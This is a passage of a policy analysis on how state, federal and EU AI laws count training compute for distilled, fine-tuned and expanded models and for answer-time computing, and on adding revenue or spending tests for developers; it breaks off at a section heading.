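MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI calculates that, at a guess of 10,000 tokens each, these would total 100 billion tokens, more than 20 times the dataset used to train R1's students. Training a model with V3's 37 billion active parameters on all these tokens would take 2.2×10^22 operations, or 0.7% of V3's original training run. Distillation on this scale could noticeably improve a model but would barely change the amount of compute counted under the law.

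Distillation is hard to prove without the developer's records. One method compares the words and phrases that different models use unusually often. Its results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI isn't sure how much weight to give this evidence, and mentions suggestions that Anthropic's models might in turn have learned from DeepSeek's. The web is now full of AI-written text, so a model can pick up another's habits unintentionally. A coverage clause that depends on whether one model was trained on another's outputs would need a right to inspect training data.

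### New York's deleted clause

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, covered some distilled models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model in two ways. The first definition required more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million. The second covered a model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" of the first kind, if the distilled model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

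The bill defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Because it mentioned output, it covered training on text as well as on probabilities. But it left several ways out:

- A student as large as its teacher would not count, and neither, arguably, would one that was clearly weaker.
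- Reinforcement learning in which the teacher only grades the student's answers is probably not "supervised learning".
- A student's own student would escape, because the teacher had to pass the 10^26 test itself.

R1's students would have escaped as well, since R1 used only about 3.5×10^24 operations.

The $5 million floor was also hard to apply because it depended on what counted as a model's "final training run". At the rental price and chip speed from the V3 example, distilling R1 into the 32-billion-parameter student would cost about $1,400. Including the training of the student's base model would raise the total to about $5.7 million. A student like this one, with a teacher trained on more than 10^26 operations, would be covered only if the "final training run" included the base model's training, which another company had done earlier.

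Even if the bill covered a student model, its developer didn't necessarily have any duties. The duties applied only to a "large developer", one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. Suppose Model A was Model B's teacher. At the same rates, training A would cost about $330 million and training B about $8 million. A company that trained both would have needed a safety protocol for each, but a company that trained only B, using answers it bought from A's developer, would have had no duties.

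The clause would thus have worked best against a large company that distilled its own flagship model into a cheaper product. This common practice is worth covering because such products often have far more users than the flagship. The clause would have done little about a smaller company distilling someone else's model.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it. In her memorandum, she objected that it would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She also wanted developers to publish frameworks with standardized criteria, according to Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (2025). Neither reason is specific to distillation.

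A better explanation is that the negotiations started from a different text. Hochul's opening proposal copied California's SB 53 almost verbatim, as City & State New York (2025) reported, and the final version used that law as its base. SB 53 had no distillation clause, so New York's clause seems to have disappeared with the rest of the old text, rather than because anyone showed that it wouldn't work.

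### Whether SB 53 counts the teacher's compute

The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), counts the computing power used for the original training run and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation ...". Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the New York act's scope as identical to that of California's law, apart from exceptions for academic research and for models with no link to New York.

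On the most natural reading, this leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. The "preceding foundation model" is the one whose weights the developer modifies, which for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student is Qwen2.5-32B. The teacher, R1, supplied training text, so its own training would not count, just as the effort of writing a textbook would not count if a model were trained on it.

One could argue that the law does count the computing power used to train the teacher. The clause says what the count "shall include", which doesn't necessarily make the list complete, and a developer arguably trained the student "using" the teacher's computing power. That reading would be hard to apply because many developers keep their models' training compute secret, so a company that bought answers from one of them couldn't calculate its own total. In New York, the argument would also have to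 overcome the fact that the legislature enacted a distillation clause and then repealed it. The argument doesn't face that obstacle in California, but it is still weak there.

The state laws don't mention the compute used to generate the samples either. The case for counting this compute is stronger, at least when a developer runs its own teacher to make training data, because the developer knows how much it used and used it to train the student. A drafter who wants to include this compute should say so in the law.

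A company could use the same gap by training a model above the threshold, never releasing it, and selling a distilled student that falls below the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) calls the unreleased model an "incognito" teacher. As with Models A and B, the teacher would make the company a frontier developer, but the student that the public uses would need no transparency report.

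### How the EU counts synthetic data

A recital to the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory text before its articles, lists "synthetic data generation" among the activities that count toward a model's cumulative compute. The European Commission interprets this in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which aren't binding but show how the Commission intends to count compute.

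The European Commission (2025) expects developers who train on synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible to count the compute used to generate it, including the samples they discarded. They don't have to count the compute used to generate public synthetic data, because they may be unable to tell it from other public text. They also don't have to count the compute used to train the teacher, even if the teacher is an earlier version of the same model.

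The law firm DLA Piper gave the opposite advice on that last point. Its *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) says that anyone who distills a model trained with more than 10^23 operations must take the original model's compute into account. But the annex lists the training of "parent model(s) used in distillation" among the things providers need not include, and a drafter should rely on the annex.

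Under the EU's rule, distillation adds roughly this many operations:

D × (6S + 2kT)

Here D is the number of tokens in the samples the developer keeps, S is the number of active parameters in the student, T is the number in the teacher, and k is how many tokens the teacher generates for each one kept. Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, a third as many as training on it. If DeepSeek had kept one answer in ten, the total for the 32-billion-parameter student would be 4.0×10^21 operations, most of them for generating answers. DeepSeek reports spending 5,000 chip-hours creating the data. Even if each chip had run nonstop at 10^15 operations a second, that would be 1.8×10^22 operations, or half a percent of the compute used to train the base model.

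The EU's rule is more complete than California's, but the difference matters little when distillation comes after an ordinary training run. It matters more when a company trains a model from the start on trillions of tokens generated by a large teacher model instead of on web text.

How the law counts distillation can also matter for a model as close to the cutoff as DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train V4-Pro's specialist models but include the compute used to teach the final model to imitate them. However, the Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, so DeepSeek could reasonably arrive at an estimate above or below the cutoff.

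| Text | Training the teacher | Generating the samples | Training the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, as first passed | Not added, but a teacher above 10^26 could bring the student in | Not mentioned | Had to cost over $5 million |
| California, Illinois and New York, as amended | Not mentioned, probably excluded | Not mentioned | Counts |
| EU guidelines | Excluded | Counts unless the data are public | Counts |

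Adding all of the teacher's training compute to the student's count would overstate what small students can do, even though much of their ability comes from that training. The 1.5-billion-parameter student's base model took about 1.7×10^23 operations to train. Adding R1's training would put the student's count above V3's, although the student scored 33.8% on GPQA Diamond and V3 scored 59.1%.

### A tenfold allowance for distilled models

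Pistillo and Villalobos propose two ways to close the gap. A law could cover every student model whose teacher model is above the threshold, however little compute was used to train the student. Or it could lower the threshold for reused models in proportion to the compute that reuse saves. They estimate that reuse cuts compute by up to a factor of ten, which would lower the cutoff for a distilled model to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU.

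The evidence cited for a tenfold saving in training compute is mixed. It includes Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4 and used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute, and MiniMA, which used a fiftieth of its teacher's. Neither comparison shows that the student kept all of its teacher's abilities. TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, but that measures size, not training compute. In the one chart that holds performance constant, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving. All of this evidence predates R1. Epoch AI's later estimate of a severalfold saving suggests that tenfold is somewhat too high for general ability, though it may be too low for a narrow one.

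One advantage of a lower cutoff is that a developer doesn't need to know its teacher model's compute. In the United States, however, it would still miss these models. Model B used 5×10^24 operations, which is half the reduced threshold, and DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student used about a third of the threshold. In the EU, the reduced threshold would cover both of these models and the 14-billion-parameter student.

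Most developers now use other models' outputs somewhere in training, as DeepSeek did with V3, so the lower cutoff would soon apply to nearly all of them unless the law specified how much distillation makes a model "reused". Pistillo and Villalobos thought the burden on regulators would be small because fewer than 40 organizations had trained a model above 10^24 operations by the end of 2024, but that number has surely grown since.

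Covering student models based on their teacher's training compute is more precise, and the state laws have already removed one obstacle to it. The transparency reports they require usually let a company find out whether its teacher is above 10^26 operations, even if it doesn't know the exact figure. The rule would need a minimum size for the student model, or it would cover a graduate student who fine-tunes a small model on a thousand answers. New York's $5 million minimum was a reasonable attempt, but a minimum in operations that includes the base model's training would be clearer. A minimum of 10^24 would cover Model B and leave out the smallest student models. The rule would still miss any student model whose teacher was an efficient model below the 10^26 cutoff, as R1 was.

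## Checking whether the law counts fine-tuning and answer-time computing

SB 53 is stricter about fine-tuning than about distillation. A fine-tuned model keeps an earlier model's weights, and the law counts the operations that produced them, whereas a distilled model learns from a teacher's answers. Under a separate definition, however, a model above the compute cutoff can still have no developer who owes duties for it. The law doesn't count the operations a finished model performs when it answers.

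### What SB 53 adds to the original run

Subdivision (i)(1) of SB 53's definitions sets the compute cutoff, and (i)(2) requires developers to count compute from both the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier foundation model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the total as cumulative.

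The earlier model doesn't have to be a frontier model. Suppose a company trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and later uses another 2×10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1×10^26, so the company is a frontier developer even though neither stage crossed the cutoff alone. Executive Order 14110 left it unclear whether to add the stages together, and Pistillo and Villalobos warned that a developer could stay below the order's threshold by splitting one large run into initial training and heavy fine-tuning. SB 53 counts both stages when the same company does them.

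The clause is less clear about small updates. "Other material modifications" may mean that fine-tuning counts only when it is material, or that all fine-tuning counts and only other modifications must be material. The difference hardly matters unless a model is very close to the cutoff.

Compute for reinforcement learning has to be calculated differently because the model writes many attempts before it learns from them. Writing each token takes two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six. A model of DeepSeek-V3's size that wrote a trillion tokens of attempts and trained on all of them would therefore use 3.0×10^23 operations, about 9% of V3's initial training. If it discarded nine out of ten attempts before training, writing all the attempts would account for most of the compute. SB 53 refers to computing "for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally covers both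 writing and training, but a drafter could remove the doubt by naming both steps.

### A frontier model without a frontier developer

Suppose company A trains a model with 8×10^25 operations and releases the weights. Company B, which has no connection to A, downloads them and adds 3×10^25 operations. The total is 1.1×10^26, so B's version is a frontier model under subdivision (i).

Subdivision (h) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who has "used", or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the specifications in subdivision (i). A used 8×10^25 operations and B used 3×10^25, so on a literal reading neither is a frontier developer, and nobody has to publish a transparency report or report an incident. The model also can't pose a "catastrophic risk" as the law defines it, because the definition covers only risks from a *frontier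 developer's* development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model.

B's opponents could argue that B has "used" all the computing in the total, because subdivision (h) refers to the specifications in all of subdivision (i), including the rule that adds later training to the original run. This broader reading would suit the law's purpose, since B's model could be as dangerous as one that a single company trained from start to finish.

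The literal reading is still stronger. It is hard to say that B used computing power that another company consumed, perhaps a year earlier, without B's involvement. The adding-up rule still has a purpose under this reading, because it matters when one company performs both stages. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis of the nearly final bill, also describes the targets as developers "who harness an extraordinarily high amount of compute power", which describes companies as well as models.

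A corporate group might exploit the same wording by having one subsidiary train the base model and another finish it. SB 53 adds affiliates' revenues together for its size test but doesn't mention their compute. It also doesn't define "person", whereas the vetoed SB 1047 defined the word to include a "group of persons acting in concert". A court might still treat the parent company as the person behind both runs, but a drafter shouldn't rely on that.

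The example with two unrelated companies is mostly a future risk. It requires an open-weight model close to the cutoff, and Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest whose compute is known, used 3.8×10^25 operations. Starting from that model, B would have to add at least 6.2×10^25 operations to reach the cutoff, which would cost about $100 million at the rates in the V3 example. The problem could arise sooner if a company privately licensed its weights to another.

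Small changes to powerful models are much more common. Suppose A trains a model with 2×10^26 operations and B uses 10^24 more to train away its refusals. Only A is a frontier developer. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" frontier model, but *More on SB 53* asks, "modified by whom?" and notes that the original developer may not know about a change, and that whoever modified an open-weight model may be anonymous.

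The enacted text suggests that neither company has to publish a report on B's version. That duty falls on a frontier developer that deploys the modified version, meaning it makes the model available to a third party, and A doesn't deploy B's version. Incident reporting is less certain, because A must report incidents involving "its" frontier models and the statute doesn't specify whether B's version is still one of them.

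### How the EU and SB 1047 treat other people's models

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* gives the same figure and describes such cases as exceptional.

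In the first example, B's 3×10^25 operations are 37.5% of A's 8×10^25, so B becomes a provider. A's model is above the EU threshold of 10^25, so the Commission presumes that B's version has high-impact capabilities too. B must notify the Commission and meet the duties for models with systemic risk. For ordinary general-purpose models, a modifier's documentation duties cover only the modification.

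If the modifier can't find out or estimate how much compute the original developer used, a fixed threshold replaces the one-third of that compute. It is a third of 10^25 operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it doesn't. The modifier may therefore face a much lower threshold when the original developer keeps its figures secret. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold is 3.3×10^25 if the modifier knows the total and 3.3×10^24 if it can't find out or estimate it.

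The Commission chose a fraction because the same training data takes more compute to process in a larger model, so a fixed number would treat identical modifications differently. But a fraction also allows more unregulated training as models grow. If a model was trained with 2×10^26 operations, B could add 6×10^25, or 18 times V3's entire training compute, without reaching one third.

The one-third test can also miss a modification that takes a model across the EU threshold if the original model used between 7.5×10^24 and 10^25 operations. DeepSeek's V4-Pro used 9.7×10^24 before post-training. If that were its total, an outsider could push it past 10^25 by adding 5×10^23, about 5% of the original compute. The test wouldn't make the outsider a provider, but it is only indicative, and the Commission can designate a model on other grounds.

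By contrast, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) treated a fine-tuned model as a new covered model only if the starting model was already covered and the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. B's version of A's 8×10^25-operation model would therefore not have been covered, even though B did enough fine-tuning. If A's model had taken 2×10^26 operations to train, B would have had all of a developer's duties.

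| Who trained the model | SB 53 | SB 1047 | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A uses 8×10^25, then adds 3×10^25 itself | A is a frontier developer | Probably not covered | A is the provider throughout |
| A uses 8×10^25, B adds 3×10^25 | Frontier model, probably no frontier developer | Not covered | B becomes a provider |
| A uses 2×10^26, B adds 3×10^25 | Only A is a frontier developer | B also becomes a developer | Only A is a provider |
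| A uses 2×10^26, B adds 10^24 | Only A is a frontier developer | Only A is a developer | Only A is a provider |

SB 1047 dealt with the last case by giving A more duties. Before training, A had to explain how its tests would assess the risks of later modifications, including the removal of safeguards. It also had to take reasonable care that "covered model derivatives" didn't pose unreasonable risks. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) shows that in June 2024 this category included copies with any smaller amount of fine-tuning. By August, fine-tuning created a derivative only if it cost more than $10 million, which would buy about 6×10^24 operations at V3's rates.

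A better clause would count all the operations used to produce a model's weights, whoever performed them. It would make anyone who modified the model responsible if they added at least 10^25 operations and the total exceeded 10^26. Adding 10^25 operations would cost about $16 million at V3's rates, so the clause would spare hobbyists and most start-ups. It would cover B in the second and third rows. No sensible compute count would cover B in the last row, so a law meant to address stripped safeguards needs a duty on A, as in SB 1047, or a rule about the removal itself.

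### What the 15% rule is based on

Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one stage or several. They want to separate ordinary customization from disguised retraining. Fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the original compute, and by the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, more than any regulator could follow.

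The figure comes from a calculation based on DeepMind's 2022 scaling study, which was about initial training. Pistillo and Villalobos put the random variation in a model's prediction error at about 1%, so they needed a fall of about 2% to be 95% sure of a real improvement. They then assumed that error is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

A 2% improvement would therefore take 14.4% more compute, which they rounded up to 15%.

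The result depends heavily on the exponent. OpenAI's 2020 scaling curve implies an exponent of about −0.05, and the same calculation would then give 50%. The exponent of −0.15 also seems to apply to only part of the error. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give the usual formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the prediction error, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to data, and E is the error that no amount of training removes. An exponent near −0.15 describes how fast the last two terms shrink, but Pistillo and Villalobos applied it to the total error. With DeepMind's constants, E is nearly nine tenths of the total for a model like the 70-billion-parameter one DeepMind studied. Cutting the total by 2% would then take about three times the compute, not 14.4% more.

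Prediction error on general text is also a poor measure of what fine-tuning achieves. Pistillo and Villalobos chart three families of fine-tuned models, including Google's Minerva, which was trained further on mathematics. Less than 10% more compute could considerably improve these models' narrow skills. DeepSeek-R1 is a clearer example. Its extra training took about 5% as many chip-hours as V3's training, so the 15% rule would count none of it, yet it roughly doubled V3's score on competition math.

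Reinforcement learning has since grown far beyond what the rule's drafters assumed. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it described the model's reinforcement learning as running at the scale of initial training. That would put it near 100% of initial training compute, compared with about 1% for typical post-training before reasoning models. Other leading companies rarely publish this figure, so outsiders don't know how typical Grok 4 is. The 15% rule would count runs as large as the one xAI described but miss efficient ones like R1's.

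California would gain nothing by adopting the 15% rule. Under SB 53, a developer that trains a model with 9.5×10^25 operations and fine-tunes it with another 10% is above the cutoff, but under the 15% rule it would be below. Pistillo and Villalobos also overstate the rule's reach when they write that it would cover models trained with 1.5×10^25 operations. Adding 15% brings such a model to only 1.7×10^25. To reach 10^26 that way, a developer has to start from about 8.7×10^25.

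### Growing a small model into a larger one

Developers can also save compute through model expansion. They train a small model, copy its parameters into part of a larger one, and continue training. The larger model learns faster than it would from scratch because part of it is already trained.

Pistillo and Villalobos put the saving at 20% to 76%, based on several studies of mostly small models. One method saved 44.7% on BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million parameters, and 22.5% on GPT-2 Medium, which has about 350 million. Another method saved 76% on an image-recognition model and 39.2% on BERT-Base. These results don't show how much a developer would save on a model thousands of times larger.

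SB 53 already adds together the compute from the two stages when one developer performs both, since expansion is surely a material modification. The Commission's guidelines also count the compute used to train any existing weights that a developer builds into a new model, including weights it merges from several models. SB 53 is less clear about merging because it refers to "the original training run" in the singular.

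Pistillo and Villalobos would go further and lower the US cutoff for expanded models to 5×10^25 operations, or even 2×10^25, to offset the compute that expansion saves. That seems hard to justify, because expansion is one of many ways to train more efficiently and its largest reported saving is only about fourfold. Nobody proposes a special cutoff for V3's mixture-of-experts design, which reduced compute about 18-fold.

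### Substituting longer answers for training

A finished model can use more compute on a question by reasoning for longer, which Ellis-Mohr and colleagues call sequential inference scaling, or by making several attempts, which they call parallel inference scaling. In the first, the model writes out intermediate steps and may correct itself before answering. In the second, it produces many independent answers, and a program picks the best or most common one.

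Game-playing programs showed the effect early. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, was much stronger when it searched through possible moves than when its neural network chose a move directly. The network's training was the same in both cases.

The benefit of repeated attempts is easy to calculate if they are independent. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is:

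1 − (1 − p)^N

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. But the extra attempts help only if someone can recognize the right answer. A program can quickly check whether code works or an attack has opened a locked system, but checking instructions for growing a virus takes a laboratory. Extra inference should therefore replace training more easily in hacking than in biological weapons.

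Kimi K3's attack on a simulated company network shows how much answer-time computing could matter. The model succeeded in one of ten attempts. If that is its true success rate, 22 attempts would give it a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, although active defenders at a real company might notice the failed attempts.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that, for most tasks, using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100, after which the gains level off. For mathematics and programming, they estimate that using 100,000 to a million times the normal inference compute reduces the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

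These rates come mainly from a 2023 Epoch AI analysis that Villalobos co-wrote. Pistillo and Villalobos support them with results from AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 programming system, and a 2024 study of repeated sampling. In one chart, ten times as many samples helped as much as five times the training compute. In another, increasing inference compute a thousandfold helped more than increasing training compute a hundredfold. Both charts show gains from repeated attempts, so they don't measure what today's reasoning models gain from a longer train of thought.

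Newer work hasn't settled on a better rate. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues built a mathematical model of reasoning that reproduces the common experimental finding that accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of inference compute, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute by the same factor. In their model, the best way to spend inference compute also varies with the task's difficulty and the AI model's ability, which makes a single exchange rate unlikely. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations might need only 10^24 with enough inference, but gives this as an illustration rather than a measurement.

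The EU and California both count reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to reason, as training. Their totals exclude only the compute the model later uses to produce answers. Caputo (2025) is therefore only partly right to argue, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, that the AI Act's phrase about cumulative training compute would have to be "stretched quite far" to capture what makes reasoning models capable.

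### Whether a law could count inference

Ansari finds that the EU's threshold, the revoked US executive order and the UK's emerging rules don't address inference. SB 53 doesn't count it either, because its cutoff applies to the computing power used to train a model, and using more computing power to produce an answer doesn't modify the model.

Adding up all of a model's inference would mostly measure its popularity. A popular homework helper could cross a legal cutoff while a dangerous model with a dozen users stayed below it. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite Google's report that inference took 60% of its machine-learning energy from 2019 to 2021. A model with V3's active parameters uses 7.4×10^10 operations per token, so if it served a trillion tokens a day, its inference would exceed its initial training compute in 45 days.

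Pistillo and Villalobos would instead look at the compute spent on each request, convert the excess into training operations and add it to the training count. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 operations normally uses 10^11 per request. If its developer raises that to 10^15, they count the model as having 100 times more training compute, or 10^26 operations. The increase per request is ten-thousandfold, not a thousandfold as they write. 10^11 operations is also roughly what a model of that size needs for a single token, not a whole answer.

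Even with corrected numbers, the conversion would cover too much. If long reasoning counted as a hundredfold increase in computing, almost any reasoning model trained with more than 10^24 operations would exceed the US cutoff. DeepSeek-R1 would count as 3.5×10^26 operations. A legislature that wanted to cover all these models could set the cutoff at 10^24 without requiring anyone to measure the computing used to produce answers.

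A harder problem is that developers often don't control how much inference their models are used for. Ansari distinguishes the developer who trains a model from the company that runs it, the user who asks the questions, and anyone who fine-tunes it or builds tools around it. A user can often choose how long a model reasons, send the same question a thousand times and combine the answers in other software. With an open-weight model, the user can do all this on private hardware. A developer therefore can't know before training how much inference people will use. Counting inference would weaken one of the main advantages of a compute threshold, which is that developers can know in advance whether the law applies.

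Cloud companies could measure some answer-time computing, but they would have to track huge numbers of small, often automated requests instead of a few large training runs. Ansari also warns that monitoring individual queries intrudes on users' privacy far more than monitoring training does. Ansari's survey covers 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference, 15 of which can already use commercial technology. But that count applies to a cooperative company running the model for users of low to medium capability, and none of the methods was adequate against a state-level operator.

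A law can still regulate the answer-time computing that developers control. A company that offers a model through its own service knows the longest reasoning and the most parallel attempts it sells. The law could require the company to disclose those limits and run its risk tests at the highest settings. An open-weight model has no such limits, so the law could instead set a spending level for the tests, such as the $10,000 that a determined criminal might spend on one attack.

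## Adding a test of company revenue or spending

Better counting rules would still leave Model B below the cutoff, because its developer really did use few operations. A legislature can also add a test of the developer's revenue or AI spending. If the law joins this test to the compute cutoff with "and", a developer must meet both, so the law covers fewer companies than the cutoff alone would. Joining them with "or" covers more companies, because meeting either test is enough.

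The three state laws and the FRONTIER Act all say "and".

### Why California's $500 million test can't reach Model B

The enacted text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies the $500 million revenue test only to frontier developers, so the law doesn't cover a company that has never started training a frontier model, whatever its revenue. This excludes Model B's developer, even though it earns $2 billion a year, four times the required figure.

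The revenue test determines only which frontier developers have the heavier duties. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. This estimate is rough, and it conflicts with the article's incorrect statement that no model has crossed 10^26 operations. If that were true, the law would cover hardly anyone.

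A drafter who changes "and" to "or" must also extend SB 53's duties to models below the cutoff. Those duties concern only frontier models, so if California made Model B's developer a covered company and changed nothing else, the company would have to write a framework that applied to none of its models.

### How the revenue figure rose to $500 million

SB 1047, the 2024 bill, had a compute cutoff and a $100 million minimum training cost, but no test of company size. In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected to this focus on the largest and most expensive models, warning that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". The next bill still kept the compute cutoff, and legislators then added a condition that narrowed the bill's scope further.

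In early July 2025, SB 53 applied to anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever their size. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then added a revenue threshold of $100 million a year to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. The bill had only one set of duties at that stage, so a company with a frontier model and $90 million in annual revenue would have been exempt from all of them.

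Amendments in early September raised the figure to $500 million. In its second analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the increase among several changes made "to address opposition concerns" and gives no separate reason for choosing $500 million. The same amendments split the duties into two tiers. Frontier developers earning between $100 million and $500 million no longer faced the heavier duties, but those earning less than $100 million now had to report incidents and publish a short transparency report.

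Another change on that list mattered more for efficient models. In the July version, a developer that had trained one model above the cutoff had duties for its *foundation models*, including those below the cutoff. It had to publish a transparency report for each new foundation model, and its safety protocol had to explain how, if at all, it excluded models that posed no material catastrophic risk. A company that had trained both Model A and Model B would have had to report on B. California removed foundation models below the cutoff from the bill in September, in the same round of concessions that raised the revenue figure. The July rule would have covered many of the leading companies' smaller models.

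### The FRONTIER Act's two larger tiers

The Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft in Congress, started with California's revenue figure. It defined large frontier developers as those with gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to ArcaMax. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft also set a revenue threshold for the basic category of frontier developer, which the state laws don't do.

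The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, dropped the revenue threshold for the basic category and added spending to the tests for the higher ones. Under the bill text on Rep. Trahan's website, a developer must meet both figures in a tier's row of this table, counted over the previous 36 months, to fall into that tier. The duties are taken from the summary by Rep. Trahan's office, and developers in each tier also owe the duties of the tiers below it.

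| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports that cover risk assessments; incident reports |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A published framework, a yearly audit of compliance with it, registration |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Assessment by a licensed outside organization of whether the safeguards are adequate |

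All three tiers require a model above 10^26 operations, so the spending test can't cover Model B either. Like California's revenue test, the spending test narrows the law.

The federal revenue figure of $50 million over three years averages about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of California's $500 million. Spending is therefore the harder test for most developers to meet. At the rates in the V3 example, $1 billion would buy about 6×10^26 operations, enough for six training runs at the cutoff. A start-up could train one frontier model and spend well under $1 billion.

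The federal test also covers companies sooner, because it uses the total on the first day of every month. Suppose both laws are fully in effect and a laboratory that has already spent $1 billion starts selling access to its frontier model in January, at $60 million a month. Under the FRONTIER Act, it becomes a large frontier developer on February 1 and has 90 days to publish a framework. Its revenue passes $500 million in September, but California's law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so the heavier duties there start the following January.

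The bill's definition of AI spending needs work. It covers money for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating any kind of artificial intelligence, however the company accounts for the expense. A carmaker's spending on self-driving would therefore count, along with its spending on language models. The definition also doesn't specify how to divide the cost of a data center used both to train models and to serve customers.

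The other problem is the definition of "affiliate". California's includes companies under direct or indirect control, while the federal one mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, the federal definition leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly, which is the usual corporate structure. A court might well read it more broadly, but adding "directly or" would remove the ambiguity.

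Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but objects to its requiring both revenue and spending. A research company could spend well over $10 billion before it had any sales without ever counting as a very large developer. King would require only one of the two. That would fix the problem for a laboratory with a frontier model, but developers would still have to meet the compute threshold as well, so Model B would remain outside the law whichever figure its developer met.

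### The case for regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, go much further by proposing a law that ignores training compute. Their sample clause covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure, which they offer as an illustration, is three times the average yearly spending that the FRONTIER Act requires for a developer to count as large, but the clause doesn't require the developer to have trained a model of any particular size.

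Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly compare the regulation of banks and medicines, and they think AI developers are more like banks. Regulators approve each drug because a drug stays much the same once it leaves the factory. Much of banking law applies to the bank as a whole and varies with its size, because a bank's products change constantly and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. AI models change every few months, while the list of companies able to spend billions of dollars on them changes slowly.

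They also describe dangers that a law about individual models would miss. A company might fail to protect an algorithm that would let a foreign government build powerful models of its own. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. Two models might be dangerous only together, such as a skilled agent without secret information about viruses and a much weaker model that has it. Dozens of small models working together might also be as dangerous as one large one, though none is near the cutoff.

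Regulating companies by their revenue or spending avoids some of the counting problems described in earlier sections, and others that may arise in the future. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so a law that counts operations has to specify whether the repeated work counts twice. If models eventually keep learning while people use them, training will have no clear end. And if a covered model invents a better algorithm, its developer might use that algorithm to train an equally capable model below the compute threshold. Under a spending test, nobody would have to decide whether the new model should be covered because the old one was.

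The duties could be simpler too. A covered company could disclose, at regular intervals, any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in any of its models, and what tests it had run. It wouldn't matter whether the latest version was a "new" model or a modification. For Model B, this would be an improvement over SB 53 if its developer spends enough to be covered.

A legislature could also combine the two approaches by using a compute cutoff to select companies and then regulating everything those companies do. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps some of the faults of a compute trigger. A company that had trained only efficient models would still be exempt. The July version of SB 53 partly took this approach, since one model above the cutoff extended the law to the developer's other foundation models.

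Their proposal defines covered research vaguely, as research that aims at abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". A company could argue about that phrase for years, but the dispute would seldom matter in practice, because few companies spend $1 billion a year on general-purpose models and most of them advertise that they are pursuing such abilities.

### What a size test measures well

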